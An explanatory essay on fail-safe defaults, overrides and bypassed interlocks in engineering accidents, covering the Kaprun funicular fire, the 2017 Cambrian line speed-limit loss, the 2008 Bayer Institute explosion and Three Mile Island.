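On Tangmere, somebody had to open a valve before the train could run past a red signal without braking. Railway engineers try to make sure that a broken part stops the train instead. A stopped train cannot run into anything, and it can usually stay where it is while staff look for the fault.

Two events show the limits of this default. In 2000 a burning train at Kaprun, Austria, stopped automatically in a tunnel, and 155 people died. In 2017 the signaling computers on the Cambrian line in Wales lost several speed limits and let trains run without them.

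### How brakes and track circuits fail toward a stop

In the conventional air brake, a pipe full of compressed air runs the length of the train. Each vehicle has an air tank and a valve that lets air from the tank apply the brakes when the pressure in the pipe drops. The driver brakes by letting some air out of the pipe. If the train breaks in two, the air escapes and both halves brake.

The tanks slowly leak, so a parked train needs handbrakes as well. In other designs, oil pressure, air pressure or an electromagnet holds the brake off against a spring. If the pressure or current fails, the spring applies the brake and keeps it on for as long as necessary.

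Track circuits detect trains on a similar principle. Engineers divide the line into electrically separate sections and send a small current through the rails of each section to a relay, a switch that the current holds in the "clear" position. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails, so the current bypasses the relay, which drops to "occupied" and turns the signal behind the train red. A power cut, a broken wire or, in most cases, a broken rail also cuts off the current to the relay.

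A section therefore reads as "clear" only while the relay receives current, and as "occupied" otherwise. Engineers accept many false "occupied" readings to avoid one false "clear", because the first delays trains while the second can cause a collision. False "clear" readings, known as wrong-side failures, still happen. Rust or crushed leaves can insulate a train's wheels from the rails, so the circuit fails to detect it. At Clapham Junction in 1988, an old wire that a technician had left in place fed current to a relay while a train was in the section.

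### What stopped the train at Kaprun

The funicular at Kaprun carried skiers up to the Kitzsteinhorn glacier. A winch at the top pulled the train by cable, and 3.3 of the line's 3.9 kilometers lay in a steep tunnel. On November 11, 2000, a train with 162 people on board caught fire and stopped 600 meters into the tunnel. The fire and smoke killed 150 of them, as well as two people on the other train, which was descending through the same tunnel, and three in the station at the top.

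According to the official conclusion of September 2001, summarized in *Kaprun Tragedy (Austria)* (Azéma, 2001), somebody had illegally installed an electric fan heater in a driver's cab. The heater overheated, and hydraulic oil from a leaking tube reached the glowing heater, which was next to wood and insulation already soaked in oil. According to DW's *Chronology of the Kaprun Tragedy*, the oil came from the brake system.

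An early report in The Independent suggested that the driver may have stopped on orders from the station to "stop the train and open the doors." Investigators later found that the train was losing oil, and that the brakes came on automatically when the oil pressure fell. Fire Engineering's *"Minor" Changes Cause Terrible Disaster* says that repairers had replaced a metal pipe in the brake system with a plastic one, and presumes that the fire burned through it. Accounts differ on whether the train stopped before or after the fire took hold, but they agree that the loss of oil triggered the brakes.

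The brakes worked as designed, but they stopped the train in one of the worst places on the line. The tunnel acted as a chimney and drew smoke and heat uphill. At its normal speed of 25 km/h, the train was less than a minute and a half past the lower mouth of the tunnel and more than six minutes from the top, so carrying on would also have been dangerous.

A slightly earlier stop could have saved most of the passengers. The train ran in the open for about 530 meters, or some 77 seconds at normal speed, before entering the tunnel. The smoke would have blown away there, although climbing down from the track might have been awkward. Fire Engineering reports that people at the lower station noticed the fire as the train left but could not alert the attendant or stop the train. The passengers could not contact the attendant either.

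Once the train was in the tunnel, the operator had few options. Its technical director, Manfred Müller, said in an interview reproduced by Azéma that the operating director had wanted to reverse the train out. By then the doors were apparently open and most passengers were outside, so a train rolling downhill would have endangered them. The brakes would also have needed oil pressure to release.

### Why the doors did not open

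The doors also used the hydraulic system, so the loss of pressure that applied the brakes kept the attendant from opening the doors. Pique Newsmagazine's *Heater blamed in funicular fire* reports that the emergency system was believed to have stopped the train and made the doors malfunction. The windows were made of tough acrylic. According to Liability Risk and Insurance, the later criminal charges covered the jammed doors and the lack of emergency hammers and fire extinguishers.

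The attendant eventually unlocked the doors, and passengers forced them open by hand. By April 2001 investigators had established that all the doors were open and that most of the victims had been able to leave the train. Most of them died within 70 meters of it.

Twelve people near the back had meanwhile broken a window with a ski pole. A volunteer firefighter among them advised the others to go down past the fire, and all twelve survived. Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *Kaprun funicular disaster* recounts that most of the other passengers fled uphill, away from the flames and into the smoke. Doors that opened faster would have given people more time, but many might still have gone uphill.

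When a moving train loses pressure, it is sensible for the brakes to come on and the doors to stay shut. Once the train has stopped and is burning, closed doors trap the people inside. The designers had given the doors the same default for both situations, and had let a single leak both apply the brakes and keep the doors shut.

The European Union's current technical specification for main-line trains has separate rules for power failure and emergency exit (EUR-Lex, 2025). If the door controls lose power, the doors must stay locked. But every door must also have an emergency device that lets passengers open it when the train is moving at less than 10 km/h. Manufacturers may let the device work at any speed if using it takes at least two actions.

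A court in Salzburg acquitted all 16 defendants in February 2004. Austria had already tightened its fire rules. A ministry guideline, BMVIT's *Richtlinie zur Umsetzung des § 51 Abs. 1 des Seilbahngesetzes 2003* (2004), explains that cableway companies must have specialists check their fire protection at least every five years.

### The passenger alarm and the driver's override

Main-line trains have long had a handle that lets a passenger stop the train. In a tunnel fire, a frightened passenger who pulls it could recreate the situation at Kaprun. A train traveling at 160 km/h and braking at 0.1 g takes about 45 seconds and one kilometer to stop. If the driver doesn't brake, the train travels two kilometers in the same time, which is often enough to leave the tunnel.

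The European specification therefore requires the handle to alert the driver before any automatic braking begins. When a passenger operates it, a light and a sound alert the driver, who has 10 seconds (±1 second) to acknowledge the alarm. The passenger must be able to tell that the driver has responded. If the driver does not acknowledge the alarm in time, the brakes come on automatically, but the driver can override them at any time.

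BSI's *Railway applications passenger alarm system*, the European standard for these alarms, describes their purpose as letting the driver keep the train moving or stop it "at a safe location". The automatic braking is for cases where the driver has collapsed or hasn't noticed the alarm. This arrangement corresponds to level 6 on Sheridan's scale, where a person has a limited time to veto an automatic action.

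The rule is different at platforms. If a passenger operates the alarm while the train is standing at a platform or leaving it, the brakes apply immediately, and the driver cannot cancel them until the train has stopped. Someone may be caught in a door, and being dragged for ten seconds could kill them. Passengers can also get out easily at a platform. The exception applies from when the doors lock until part of the train has left the platform, which on-board equipment must detect.

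Germany has a similar arrangement, called *Notbremsüberbrückung* (emergency brake override). A driver can cancel emergency braking that a passenger has started and take the train out of a tunnel or off a bridge before stopping.

Both arrangements depend on the driver deciding well with very little information. A passenger may have pulled the handle because of a fire, a heart attack or a missed station. On trains with no other staff, the European rules require a voice link that the driver can open to the place where the alarm was triggered. On staffed trains, the link may connect the driver with a colleague. A driver can also acknowledge the alarm out of habit, which prevents the automatic braking, as with the British warning horn.

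If staff isolate the alarm system or it breaks down, operating the handle must apply the brakes directly. This traditional default brings back the danger of a stop in a tunnel, but it is still better than a handle that does nothing, because the train may be anywhere when someone needs help. The specification requires a permanent indication in the cab that the system is out of use.

An override would not have moved the train at Kaprun, because cancelling a command to brake does not replace oil that has leaked out of the brakes. A train that must be able to leave a tunnel during a fire needs brake and power equipment that keeps working until it is out.

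Another European rule requires an interlock that cuts off a train's power unless every door is closed and locked, so a passenger who opens a door can delay the departure of a train stopped in a tunnel. The driver therefore has a manual override for exceptional situations. Using it while people are climbing down beside the track would create the danger that kept the Kaprun train from reversing.

A default stop has to suit the place where it happens. The platform and the open air below the tunnel were good places to stop the Kaprun train, but the tunnel was not. Outside the railways, Waymo's cars blocked an ambulance by waiting in place, and at Fukushima, valves that closed when power was lost cut off cooling that a reactor needed. Equipment that applies the same default everywhere needs either a person who can postpone the default or information about its own location.

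### The restart that erased the speed limits

The Cambrian line has run without trackside signals since 2011, as a British trial of the European system. A computer called the radio block center, at the Machynlleth control center, sends each train permission to run over a stretch of line and the speed limits that apply there. A screen in the cab displays the limit, and equipment on the train enforces it.

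RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes how some of these speed limits disappeared. In October 2017 the line had seven temporary speed limits, all near level crossings where people crossing the track needed more time to see an approaching train.

Just after 11 p.m. on October 19, the radio computer restarted because a train had requested a section of track that it had already given up and that the computer had since assigned to another train. The programmers had written the software to restart in a controlled way after such a conflict, because an uncontrolled response could be dangerous. No train received permission to move during the restart, so up to this point the system had defaulted to stopping trains.

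At about 11:19 p.m. the signalers let the trains continue. The radio computer no longer held any of the temporary speed limits for the coast line, but the signalers' screen still showed them all as active.

Three trains passed over the line the next morning, and none of their drivers reported a problem. At about 10:02 a.m. a fourth train went through a 30 km/h limit near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. Its driver then reported a fault in the cab display. Nobody was hurt, but anyone at the crossing would have had three-eighths of the intended time to get across after the train came into view.

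### One stopped program, two false assurances

Restarting the radio computer erased the temporary speed limits from its memory but not the permanent ones. A separate server then had to send the temporary limits again. A signaler compared the limits on the screen with a printed list and clicked a button to let trains run.

The server ran several small programs side by side. One exchanged data with the radio computer and another with the signalers' screen. A third, the Operation thread, passed information between those two and checked that the limits in the radio computer matched those the signalers had entered. On October 19 the Operation thread was not running.

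| | Normal restart | Restart on October 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary limits in the radio computer | Erased, then sent again by the server | Erased and not sent again |
| Flags on the signalers' screen | Turn red, disappear, then return one by one in green | All return at once in green |
| Button to let trains run | Works only if the two sets of limits match | Works although they do not match |
| Alarms for broken data links | Silent, because the links work | Silent, because the links still work |

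The Operation thread sent the screen new information only when something had changed. Once the thread stopped, the screen received no updates and kept showing the green flags from before the restart. The other two programs continued to check their data links every half second and found nothing wrong. The Operation thread had no such check, known as a watchdog.

The server displayed the error message "unknown exception", but only briefly, on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. Neither the signalers' training nor the manual mentioned it. The flags had also returned in an unusual way, but nobody had told the signalers to watch for that.

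RAIB thinks a corrupted database probably stopped the Operation thread. The server stored each limit twice, once by its position in kilometers and once by its distance from beacons on the track, and matched the two records by name. In laboratory tests, changing one of the names made the thread stop the next time the server restarted and read the database. RAIB could not confirm the cause because staff had deleted the database while restoring the service, and newer entries had overwritten the server's log.

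The data had been correct on September 27, when the radio computer last restarted. The thread could therefore have been dead for up to three weeks without affecting trains, because the radio computer still held the limits. Entering or changing a limit would have revealed the fault, but routine operation didn't require either.

### Why the signalers' check could not catch it

The European standards required the speed limits that trains received to meet the highest of four safety levels, which allows roughly one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. The server met only the second-lowest level. Its supplier, Ansaldo STS, intended the signalers' check to compensate.

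A second check adds a great deal of safety if it fails independently. Suppose the radio computer restarts n times a year, the server fails to send the limits with probability a, and the signaler misses this with probability b. Trains then run without their limits

n × a × b

times a year. The Cambrian computer restarted 10 to 12 times a year. With 11 restarts and a and b both at 1 in 1,000, an undetected loss would occur about once in 91,000 years, close to the target.

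If the fault that prevents the upload also makes the screen look correct, the signaler misses it every time, so b becomes 1. The same loss then occurs about once in 91 years. A more careful signaler would not help, because the printed list and the screen match. The probabilities are illustrative, but the real system lost its limits within seven years of entering service.

No written requirement specified separate paths for the upload and the display. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and a team in Spain developed the program, probably without knowing that the system's safety depended on this separation. The hazard analysis covered the risk of the screen showing wrong limits, but not the risk of a single stopped thread making both the upload and the display fail.

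The safety case relied heavily on a French high-speed line that was going to use a similar system. During that project, engineers moved the temporary limits into memory that survives a restart, mainly so that track staff at another site would not have to verify them. This removed the weakness there by accident. Ansaldo did not make the same change in Wales because it trusted the signalers' check.

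Lloyd's Register Rail, an independent assessor, raised a concern in its most serious category because it had not seen a full independent assessment of the French server. It closed the concern after receiving a review by the French railway SNCF, but that review predated the change of memory. Network Rail, the customer, didn't notice the missing requirement either. RAIB thinks Network Rail probably lacked the experience to examine the documents rigorously enough.

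The drivers were a final safeguard, since they had to read about temporary speed limits in a weekly notice and report any that the cab did not display. On a conventional line, trackside signs and a warning in the cab would have reminded them of the limits, but drivers on the Cambrian line had only the cab screen. RAIB recognizes that drivers may trust the screen over their memory of a notice.

Network Rail could also have avoided the loss by making the limits permanent, because they would then have been in the memory that survived the restart. Temporary limits should not normally last more than six months, but some of these dated from 2014. The company had left them in place because it planned to close or upgrade the crossings.

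### Treating missing data as a failure

A track circuit needs current to show that the line is clear. The Cambrian system worked the other way around for temporary speed limits, because the radio computer needed data to slow a train down and allowed the normal speed if it had none. The computer took an empty list to mean that no temporary limits were in force, even when the server had failed to send them.

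To fail safely, the computer would need explicit confirmation that the list of limits was complete, even when the list was empty. Without that confirmation, it would hold the trains or impose a low speed everywhere. The signalers' screen would likewise keep its flags green only while fresh data arrived, and would otherwise mark them as unknown.

The British high-speed line HS1 comes closer to this. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), a letter about the Cambrian recommendations, reproduces HS1's account of its own system, in which the equipment that controls the track also stores the temporary limits. If that equipment restarts, it automatically applies all the remote protections in its area. Staff can also set a limit with a physical switch that can be padlocked and is not affected by a restart.

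This default delays trains. At 30 km/h a train takes 20 minutes to cover 10 kilometers, and at 80 km/h it takes 7.5 minutes. The delays would be tolerable if restarts happened about once a month, but frequent restarts would cause too much delay and give staff a reason to hurry through the checks. RAIB criticized the number of restarts on the Cambrian line partly because each one relied on the signalers. An update in March 2019 removed the cause of the type of restart that occurred that night.

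RAIB made five recommendations. It asked Network Rail to adopt a mandatory procedure for its role as a customer for safety-critical software, covering everything from the choice of supplier to the data it must keep for investigators. It asked the supplier, by then part of Hitachi, to review how it finds weaknesses such as shared data paths, alerts users to internal errors and protects programs against corrupted databases. Two other recommendations concerned learning from software failures across the industry and saving evidence before staff restore a service. Finally, RAIB called for a technical solution so that safety after a restart would no longer depend on procedures.

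Until that solution was ready, the control center relied on people. At first, staff had to enter every limit by hand after a restart and send out a test train. Later they restarted the computer a second time and compared the upload with a separate data logger, which gave them an independent check that the screen had not. Maintenance staff also checked daily that trains were receiving the limits.

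Since May 2022 the radio computer has kept temporary speed limits in memory that survives a restart. Network Rail tested the change and found that it eliminated the 2017 failure. Stewart cautions that conventional testing cannot fully guarantee how software will behave, so the case for the new version rests mainly on compliance with development standards. The original system had also passed an approval process based on such standards. The new memory is better evidence of safety than compliance is, because the computer no longer has to retrieve the limits from the server each time it restarts.

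## The Bayer plant explosion of 2008: an interlock bypassed to start production

On the night of August 28, 2008, a pressure vessel exploded at the Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers and injuring eight other people. Operators had bypassed an interlock designed to keep the vessel's feed valve shut until the contents were hot enough to process safely.

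People at the Institute plant disabled the protection on purpose, whereas on the Cambrian line it disappeared without anyone noticing. Some of them had done the same in earlier start-ups without an accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) reconstructs the events.

### How engineers rate an automatic shutdown

In an automatic shutdown system at a chemical plant, a sensor measures something such as temperature, and a logic unit compares the reading with a limit. If the reading is beyond the limit, the system usually moves a valve to its safe position. A spring normally moves the valve there if the power fails.

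Some faults don't trigger this default. A valve that has stood open for months can stick, and staff may not find out until they test it or need it. Two international standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for process plants, therefore rate a shutdown by its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when a hazard arises. The standards divide the scale into four safety integrity levels.

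| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

Suppose hidden dangerous failures occur at a rate λ of one per million hours, and staff test the shutdown once a year, so the interval T is 8,760 hours. Just after a test, the probability that it has failed is close to zero. It then climbs to about λT by the next test, so the average is half of that:

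λT / 2 = 0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044.

The shutdown would fail about once in 230 demands, which puts it in level 2.

Suppose operators bypass the shutdown for five days a year. It can't act on those days, which adds 5/365, or about 0.0137, to its probability of failing when needed. The total is 0.018, and the shutdown drops to level 1. If the hazard arises once in ten years, the expected time between accidents falls from about 2,300 years to 550.

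Better equipment would help little, because the bypass now contributes three times as much to the total as the hardware does. Monthly tests would cut the hardware's contribution to 0.0004 but leave the total at 0.014, still level 1. To stay in level 2 with yearly tests, the plant could bypass the interlock for only about two days a year.

Even this calculation understates the risk of many bypasses, because it assumes that the hazard is equally likely on any day. Operators often bypass a shutdown during start-up, when temperatures, levels and flows are changing and dangerous situations are most likely. If half of all dangerous situations arise during the five days of bypass, the shutdown fails about 50 percent of the times it is needed. It would not qualify for any safety integrity level, although its failure probability averaged over the year would still look acceptable.

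### What the rules require of a bypass

IEC 61511 permits bypasses because staff have to test and repair safety equipment, sometimes while the plant is running. But somebody must authorize each bypass, and a key lock or password must keep everyone else from using the bypass switch. The company must set a maximum duration for each bypass in advance. Operators must be able to see that a bypass is active, and staff must log it.

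The plant may keep running while the shutdown is bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures reduce the risk enough. For example, a second operator might watch an independent gauge, ready to use a manual shutoff. The procedures must also cover what staff have to do before they return the shutdown to service.

The American process safety rule, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1992, covers bypasses mainly through its requirements for managing change and has no separate clause on them. Before altering equipment or a procedure, a company must assess the effect on safety, state how long the change will last, obtain authorization and inform the operators. An advisory appendix includes changes to interlocks in its examples of such alterations and warns that temporary changes tend to become permanent if nobody limits them.

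The OSHA rule also requires written start-up procedures, a safety review before modified equipment starts up, and compliance with good engineering practice. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counts the American edition of IEC 61511 as good engineering practice, so the standard's requirement for keys or passwords applied to the Institute plant.

### A vessel that was safer hot

The unit at Institute produced methomyl, an insecticide from which Bayer also made another, Larvin. The process left a waste liquid containing up to about 22 percent methomyl. Bayer burned this liquid as boiler fuel, but first it had to reduce the methomyl to below 0.5 percent by breaking it down in the residue treater, a 4,500-gallon (17,000-liter) vessel.

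Methomyl releases heat and gas as it decomposes, and it decomposes faster when it is hotter or more concentrated. In normal operation, the vessel was about half full of solvent at 135°C, and waste flowed in slowly. The methomyl in the waste decomposed almost immediately, so little accumulated. In a cold vessel, methomyl would accumulate and could all decompose at once when the mixture warmed up.

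The interlock therefore kept the feed valve shut until the contents reached a minimum temperature. Other interlocks kept the valve shut if the pressure was too high or a pump was not circulating the liquid. The written procedure told operators to fill the vessel to about 30 percent with clean solvent, circulate and heat it, and have the laboratory check a sample before they let any waste in.

The vessel also had a pressure relief system, but it could handle only about 280 pounds (127 kilograms) of methomyl. The original designers had concluded that no relief system could prevent a rupture if the methomyl concentration exceeded the design limit, so they relied on the interlocks and the procedure to keep the concentration low.

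### The restart

The unit had been shut down for months while Bayer replaced the residue treater and installed a new control system. Management had set no deadline for the restart, but stocks of methomyl were running low and demand for Larvin was rising. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011) attributes the premature start to pressure to resume production.

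Engineers had not finished checking the new controls when the restart began. Operators worked from an unapproved draft of the procedure. Some quantities now appeared in different units, so operators taped conversion charts to the console. Many staff were working 60 to 70 hours a week. One solvent line was missing a valve, another valve had broken, and only one of the two centrifuges worked.

These faults upset the mixture of solvents that should have made the methomyl crystallize, so it stayed dissolved in the liquid. When operators opened the centrifuge and found no crystals, they concluded that the reactor wasn't producing any methomyl. Laboratory samples had shown concentrations of up to eight times the limit, but the staff had not looked at the results. The waste on its way to the residue treater contained as much as 40 percent methomyl.

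The centrifuge also kept stopping because its liquid level was too high. Operators took these stops for false activations caused by another fault and bypassed the shutdown. The level was high because the methomyl had not crystallized, so the stops were one of the few signs of what was wrong.

At about 4 a.m. on August 28, the operator at the control screens manually opened the feed valve and let waste into the nearly empty, unheated residue treater. Nobody could later say who had decided to skip the solvent. The night shift did not mention the feed when it handed over at 6 a.m., so the day shift's outside operator thought the vessel was still out of service and took no sample.

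When an operator started the circulation pump at 6:14 that evening, the vessel was about 30 percent full and its contents were at 60 to 65°C. The crew then added hot solvent, more than 14 hours after the first waste had gone in. The temperature began to climb because the methomyl and a related chemical were already decomposing. The steam valve was shut, but an instrument showed steam flowing, and the operator at the screens thought the heater was warming the vessel as usual.

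At about 10:25 p.m. a high-pressure alarm sounded. The operator sent two colleagues to check the vessel's vent pipe, which deposits had often blocked before, and switched the vessel to full cooling. The vessel exploded at 10:33 as they approached. One of them died at the scene and the other 41 days later. Six volunteer firefighters and two contractors needed treatment for possible chemical exposure, and the authorities told more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

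The vessel had contained at least 40 percent methomyl, some twenty times the concentration the relief system could handle.

### The heater explains the habit, but not that night

Operators had a practical reason for bypassing the temperature interlock. The vessel was originally meant to run at 85°C, but methomyl did not decompose well enough at that temperature, so engineers raised the minimum to 135°C and added a heater. More than one operator told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130°C.

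With the interlock on, the operators could therefore never have started the feed. When the solvent was within five or ten degrees of the target, some of them bypassed the interlock and opened the valve by hand. Heat from the decomposing methomyl then raised the solvent to the target temperature. This had worked because the vessel already held hot, circulating solvent, so the first waste to arrive broke down quickly.

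On August 28 the vessel had no solvent to heat in the morning and was still about 70 degrees too cold in the evening. The crew opened the feed valve without first trying the heater, so the heater's weakness could not have been what kept the vessel cold. The bypass, previously used when the vessel was five degrees too cold, now let the crew skip the heating step entirely. The interlock could only be on or off, so bypassing it for a small deviation also removed the protection against a very large one.

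Tangmere's crew had also used a bypass when they needed only a single override. Between 2004 and 2007, Bayer removed the first-line supervisors who had worked alongside each shift and were most likely to notice a bypass. The railway company had similarly stopped sending inspectors. The Bayer unit's technical adviser worked days and had gone home before the explosion.

The investigators' accounts differ on how much management knew. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board writes in its full report that managers were so far removed from the unit that they were unaware of the bypassing. In the press release, its investigations manager, John Vorderbrueggen, said that earlier crews had bypassed the interlock "with managers' knowledge". According to the report, supervisors commonly left their passwords logged in so that operators could bypass troublesome safety systems. So someone with authority over the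 interlocks must have known that operators bypassed some of them, even if senior managers did not know about this one.

### Would a bypass rule have prevented the explosion?

Bayer already had some controls on bypassing interlocks, including a password that operators were not supposed to have. The table compares the requirements of IEC 61511 with what investigators found.

| Requirement | At Institute |
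|---|---|
| Authorization | A supervisor's login stayed open during start-up, so anybody at the console could bypass an interlock |
| Time limit | Programmers left the circulation interlock bypassed after the control upgrade |
| Display | The control system showed the status of the safety interlocks on a color-coded screen, but the start-up went ahead |
| Substitute protection | Laboratory samples might have revealed the danger, but nobody took the required samples from the vessel |
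| Restoration | The safety review before start-up did not ensure that the interlocks were back in service |

In 1993, under a previous owner, an explosion in the same unit killed a worker. Investigators recommended revising the procedure for bypassing interlocks to cover temporary bypasses during start-up. The next fatal explosion, in 2008, involved such a bypass. OSHA had cited Bayer in 2005 over its hazard analyses but did not verify that the company had corrected the deficiencies. Another written rule would probably have changed little without enforcement.

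An enforced password might well have prevented the explosion. The operator would have had to call a supervisor at four in the morning and explain why the valve needed to open, when the screen showed a cold, nearly empty vessel. But if the supervisor regarded the bypass as a normal part of starting up, he or she might have quickly approved it.

A time limit on the bypass would have had to be very short. The feed ran at about 1.5 gallons (5.7 liters) a minute. At 40 percent methomyl, it would have taken roughly an hour to deliver 127 kilograms of methomyl, the most the relief system could handle. A limit of one shift, which might be reasonable for repairing a sensor, would have been far too long.

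A better remedy was to design a start-up that operators could complete without a bypass. Bayer could have installed a stronger heater, or studied whether 130°C was safe and lowered the set point. It could also have split the limit, so that a supervisor could authorize feeding between 125 and 135°C but nobody could open the valve below 125°C. If the operators described the heater correctly, the split limit would have allowed the usual start-ups and blocked the one on August 28.

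Fixing the heater alone would not have been enough. The crew also bypassed the centrifuge's shutdown, which was unrelated to the heater, and skipped steps they could have taken even with the faulty heater. The plant needed both a temperature interlock that worked in an ordinary start-up and a password that people could not get around. Without a workable start-up, supervisors would have had to choose between sharing the password and stopping production.

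The company could have discovered this in 2005, when a team reviewed the unit's hazards. The team noted that operators could change alarm settings without authorization and that the unit had no separate safety system, but it made no recommendation about access. It rated the risk of a runaway reaction as acceptable because it assumed that the temperature interlock would always be on. In terms of the earlier calculation, the team used the interlock's normal probability of failure for start-up, when the actual probability was often 1.

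The press release calls the bypass a principal cause. The full report describes the interlocks as part of the most important layer of protection, but its formal list of causes does not include the bypass as a separate item. The five causes listed are untested equipment, poor training, malfunctions, feeding before the vessel was full and hot, and the excess methomyl. The bypass allowed the early feeding. With the interlock on, the valve would have stayed shut, and the other failures would have caused a long and expensive delay.

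The U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that Bayer check every assumption in its hazard analyses, including the risk that people would deliberately bypass a safeguard. It also asked for an independent study of the control rooms, covering fatigue and training. According to the board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, Bayer commissioned the study and reported that it had made all the improvements, and the board closed that recommendation in April 2013.

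### The tank next to the vessel

On the night of the explosion, a tank about 70 feet (21 meters) from the residue treater held 13,700 pounds (6.2 metric tons) of methyl isocyanate. This chemical killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. A blanket of woven steel rope protected the tank from debris and from a fire that burned for more than four hours, and the tank was not damaged.

The largest piece of the vessel, which weighed over two metric tons, flew in another direction. Investigators calculated that if it had hit the top of the frame that held the blanket, the frame could have bent about four inches (10 centimeters), just far enough to touch a pipe on the tank and possibly cause a leak. This estimate was deliberately pessimistic, since it ignored a rack of pipes in the way and assumed that the blanket absorbed none of the impact.

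The possibility still matters when deciding how strictly to guard an interlock. If the operators who bypassed it considered the risk at all, they were weighing a delayed start against a risk to their own unit. People in the surrounding valley bore part of that risk but had no say in the bypass. The unit's air monitors for methyl isocyanate were also out of order, and Bayer's emergency staff, who did not know this, were reassured when the monitors gave no alarm.

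Bayer did not rebuild the methomyl unit. In January 2011 it announced that it would stop making and storing methyl isocyanate at Institute.

### Later accidents in California and Kentucky

Plants still start up with safety shutdowns that cannot work, though not always because someone deliberately bypassed them. On November 19, 2023, a tube burst inside a furnace at a Marathon fuel plant in Martinez, California, during the first start-up of a converted unit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025) found that the furnace had an automatic shutdown for low flow, with its own flow meter. But a manual valve that should have been closed was open, so much of the liquid passed through the meter and then went around the furnace. The meter therefore showed enough flow, and the shutdown did not activate.

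The tubes reached 932°C, above their design limit of 604°C, because there was too little liquid to cool them and the air supply was blocked at two of the four burners in use. The staff could have shut the furnace down from the control room, but they sent an operator to turn off burners by hand. A tube burst while he stood beside it, and he suffered third-degree burns over more than 80 percent of his body.

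Nobody knew that a bypass existed, so a bypass log would not have helped. Marathon had searched its plants for such diversions after a similar accident in 2018 and missed this one. Better labels and a check of every valve before start-up would have been more useful. At Institute, the same kind of check should have found the closed steam valve.

These investigations begin with an accident, so they can't show how often operators bypass an interlock without causing one. Surveys of defeated machine guards come closer to measuring that for factories.

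On November 12, 2024, a reactor making caramel coloring at a Givaudan plant in Louisville, Kentucky, exploded after a runaway decomposition, killing two workers and seriously injuring three others, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026) reported. The board's chairman, Steve Owens, said that the relief system was not designed for such a reaction, according to Insurance Journal's *Kentucky Food-Color Plant Was ‘Catastrophe Waiting to Happen,’ CSB Says* (2026). The relief system at Institute was also inadequate for a runaway reaction. Bayer's predecessors had recognized that danger and relied on interlocks to prevent it, but operators bypassed them.

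## Three Mile Island and Fukushima: an override that was too easy and a default that was wrong

On March 28, 1979, emergency pumps at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began pouring water into a reactor that was losing coolant. The crew thought the reactor had too much water, so an operator cut the flow by more than 90 percent after two and a half minutes, and about half the core melted.

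On March 11, 2011, a tsunami cut power to a circuit that detected broken pipes at unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. By default, a loss of current in that circuit closed the valves of a cooling system that needed no pumps. The operators took more than two and a half hours to realize the valves had closed, and some managers still believed the next morning that the system was cooling the reactor.

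Both reactors had already shut down. Shutdown stops the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 percent of full power. A closed feed valve would have kept the vessel at the Bayer plant safe, whereas a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down.

### A rising water level in a leaking reactor

The Three Mile Island reactor was running at 97 percent power when the pumps that fed its steam generators stopped shortly after 4 a.m. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, reconstructed what followed.

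| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction |
| 13 seconds | The relief valve should close but stays open |
| 2 minutes | Emergency injection starts automatically at about 1,000 gallons (3,800 liters) a minute |
| About 4.5 minutes | An operator stops one injection pump and cuts the other to under 100 gallons (380 liters) a minute |
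| 5.5 minutes | Steam bubbles begin to form in the reactor's coolant |
| 1 hour 14 minutes to 1 hour 41 minutes | Operators turn off the main coolant pumps, which are shaking because they are pumping steam as well as water |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a backup valve, which stops the leak |
| About 3 hours 20 minutes | Operators restore full injection, but only for 18 minutes |

A light on the control panel showed only that the control system had signaled the relief valve to close, but it suggested that the valve had closed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that no instrument measured the water level in the core. The crew judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank that is connected to the reactor circuit and holds water with steam above it.

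The stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, so the water level the operators were watching rose while the reactor was emptying.

The operators had been trained to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, which they called "going solid". A full pressurizer has no steam left to cushion changes in pressure, so the pressure is harder to control and the system may be damaged. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut the injection, told the commission that the rapidly rising level had made him think too much water was being injected.

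In the first 100 minutes the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons (121,000 liters) of coolant, more than a third of its supply, at an average of 320 gallons a minute. The reduced injection supplied less than a third of what was leaking. Full injection would have supplied three times the average loss, although the higher pressure would also have forced more water out through the valve. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection alone.

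The operators had evidence of a leak. The pressure kept falling, which does not fit a system that is too full. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C), and one procedure gave 200°F (93°C) as the sign of an open valve. But the valves had leaked slightly for some time, and the crew was used to readings near 200°F. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. Another operator, Craig Faust, said he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel.

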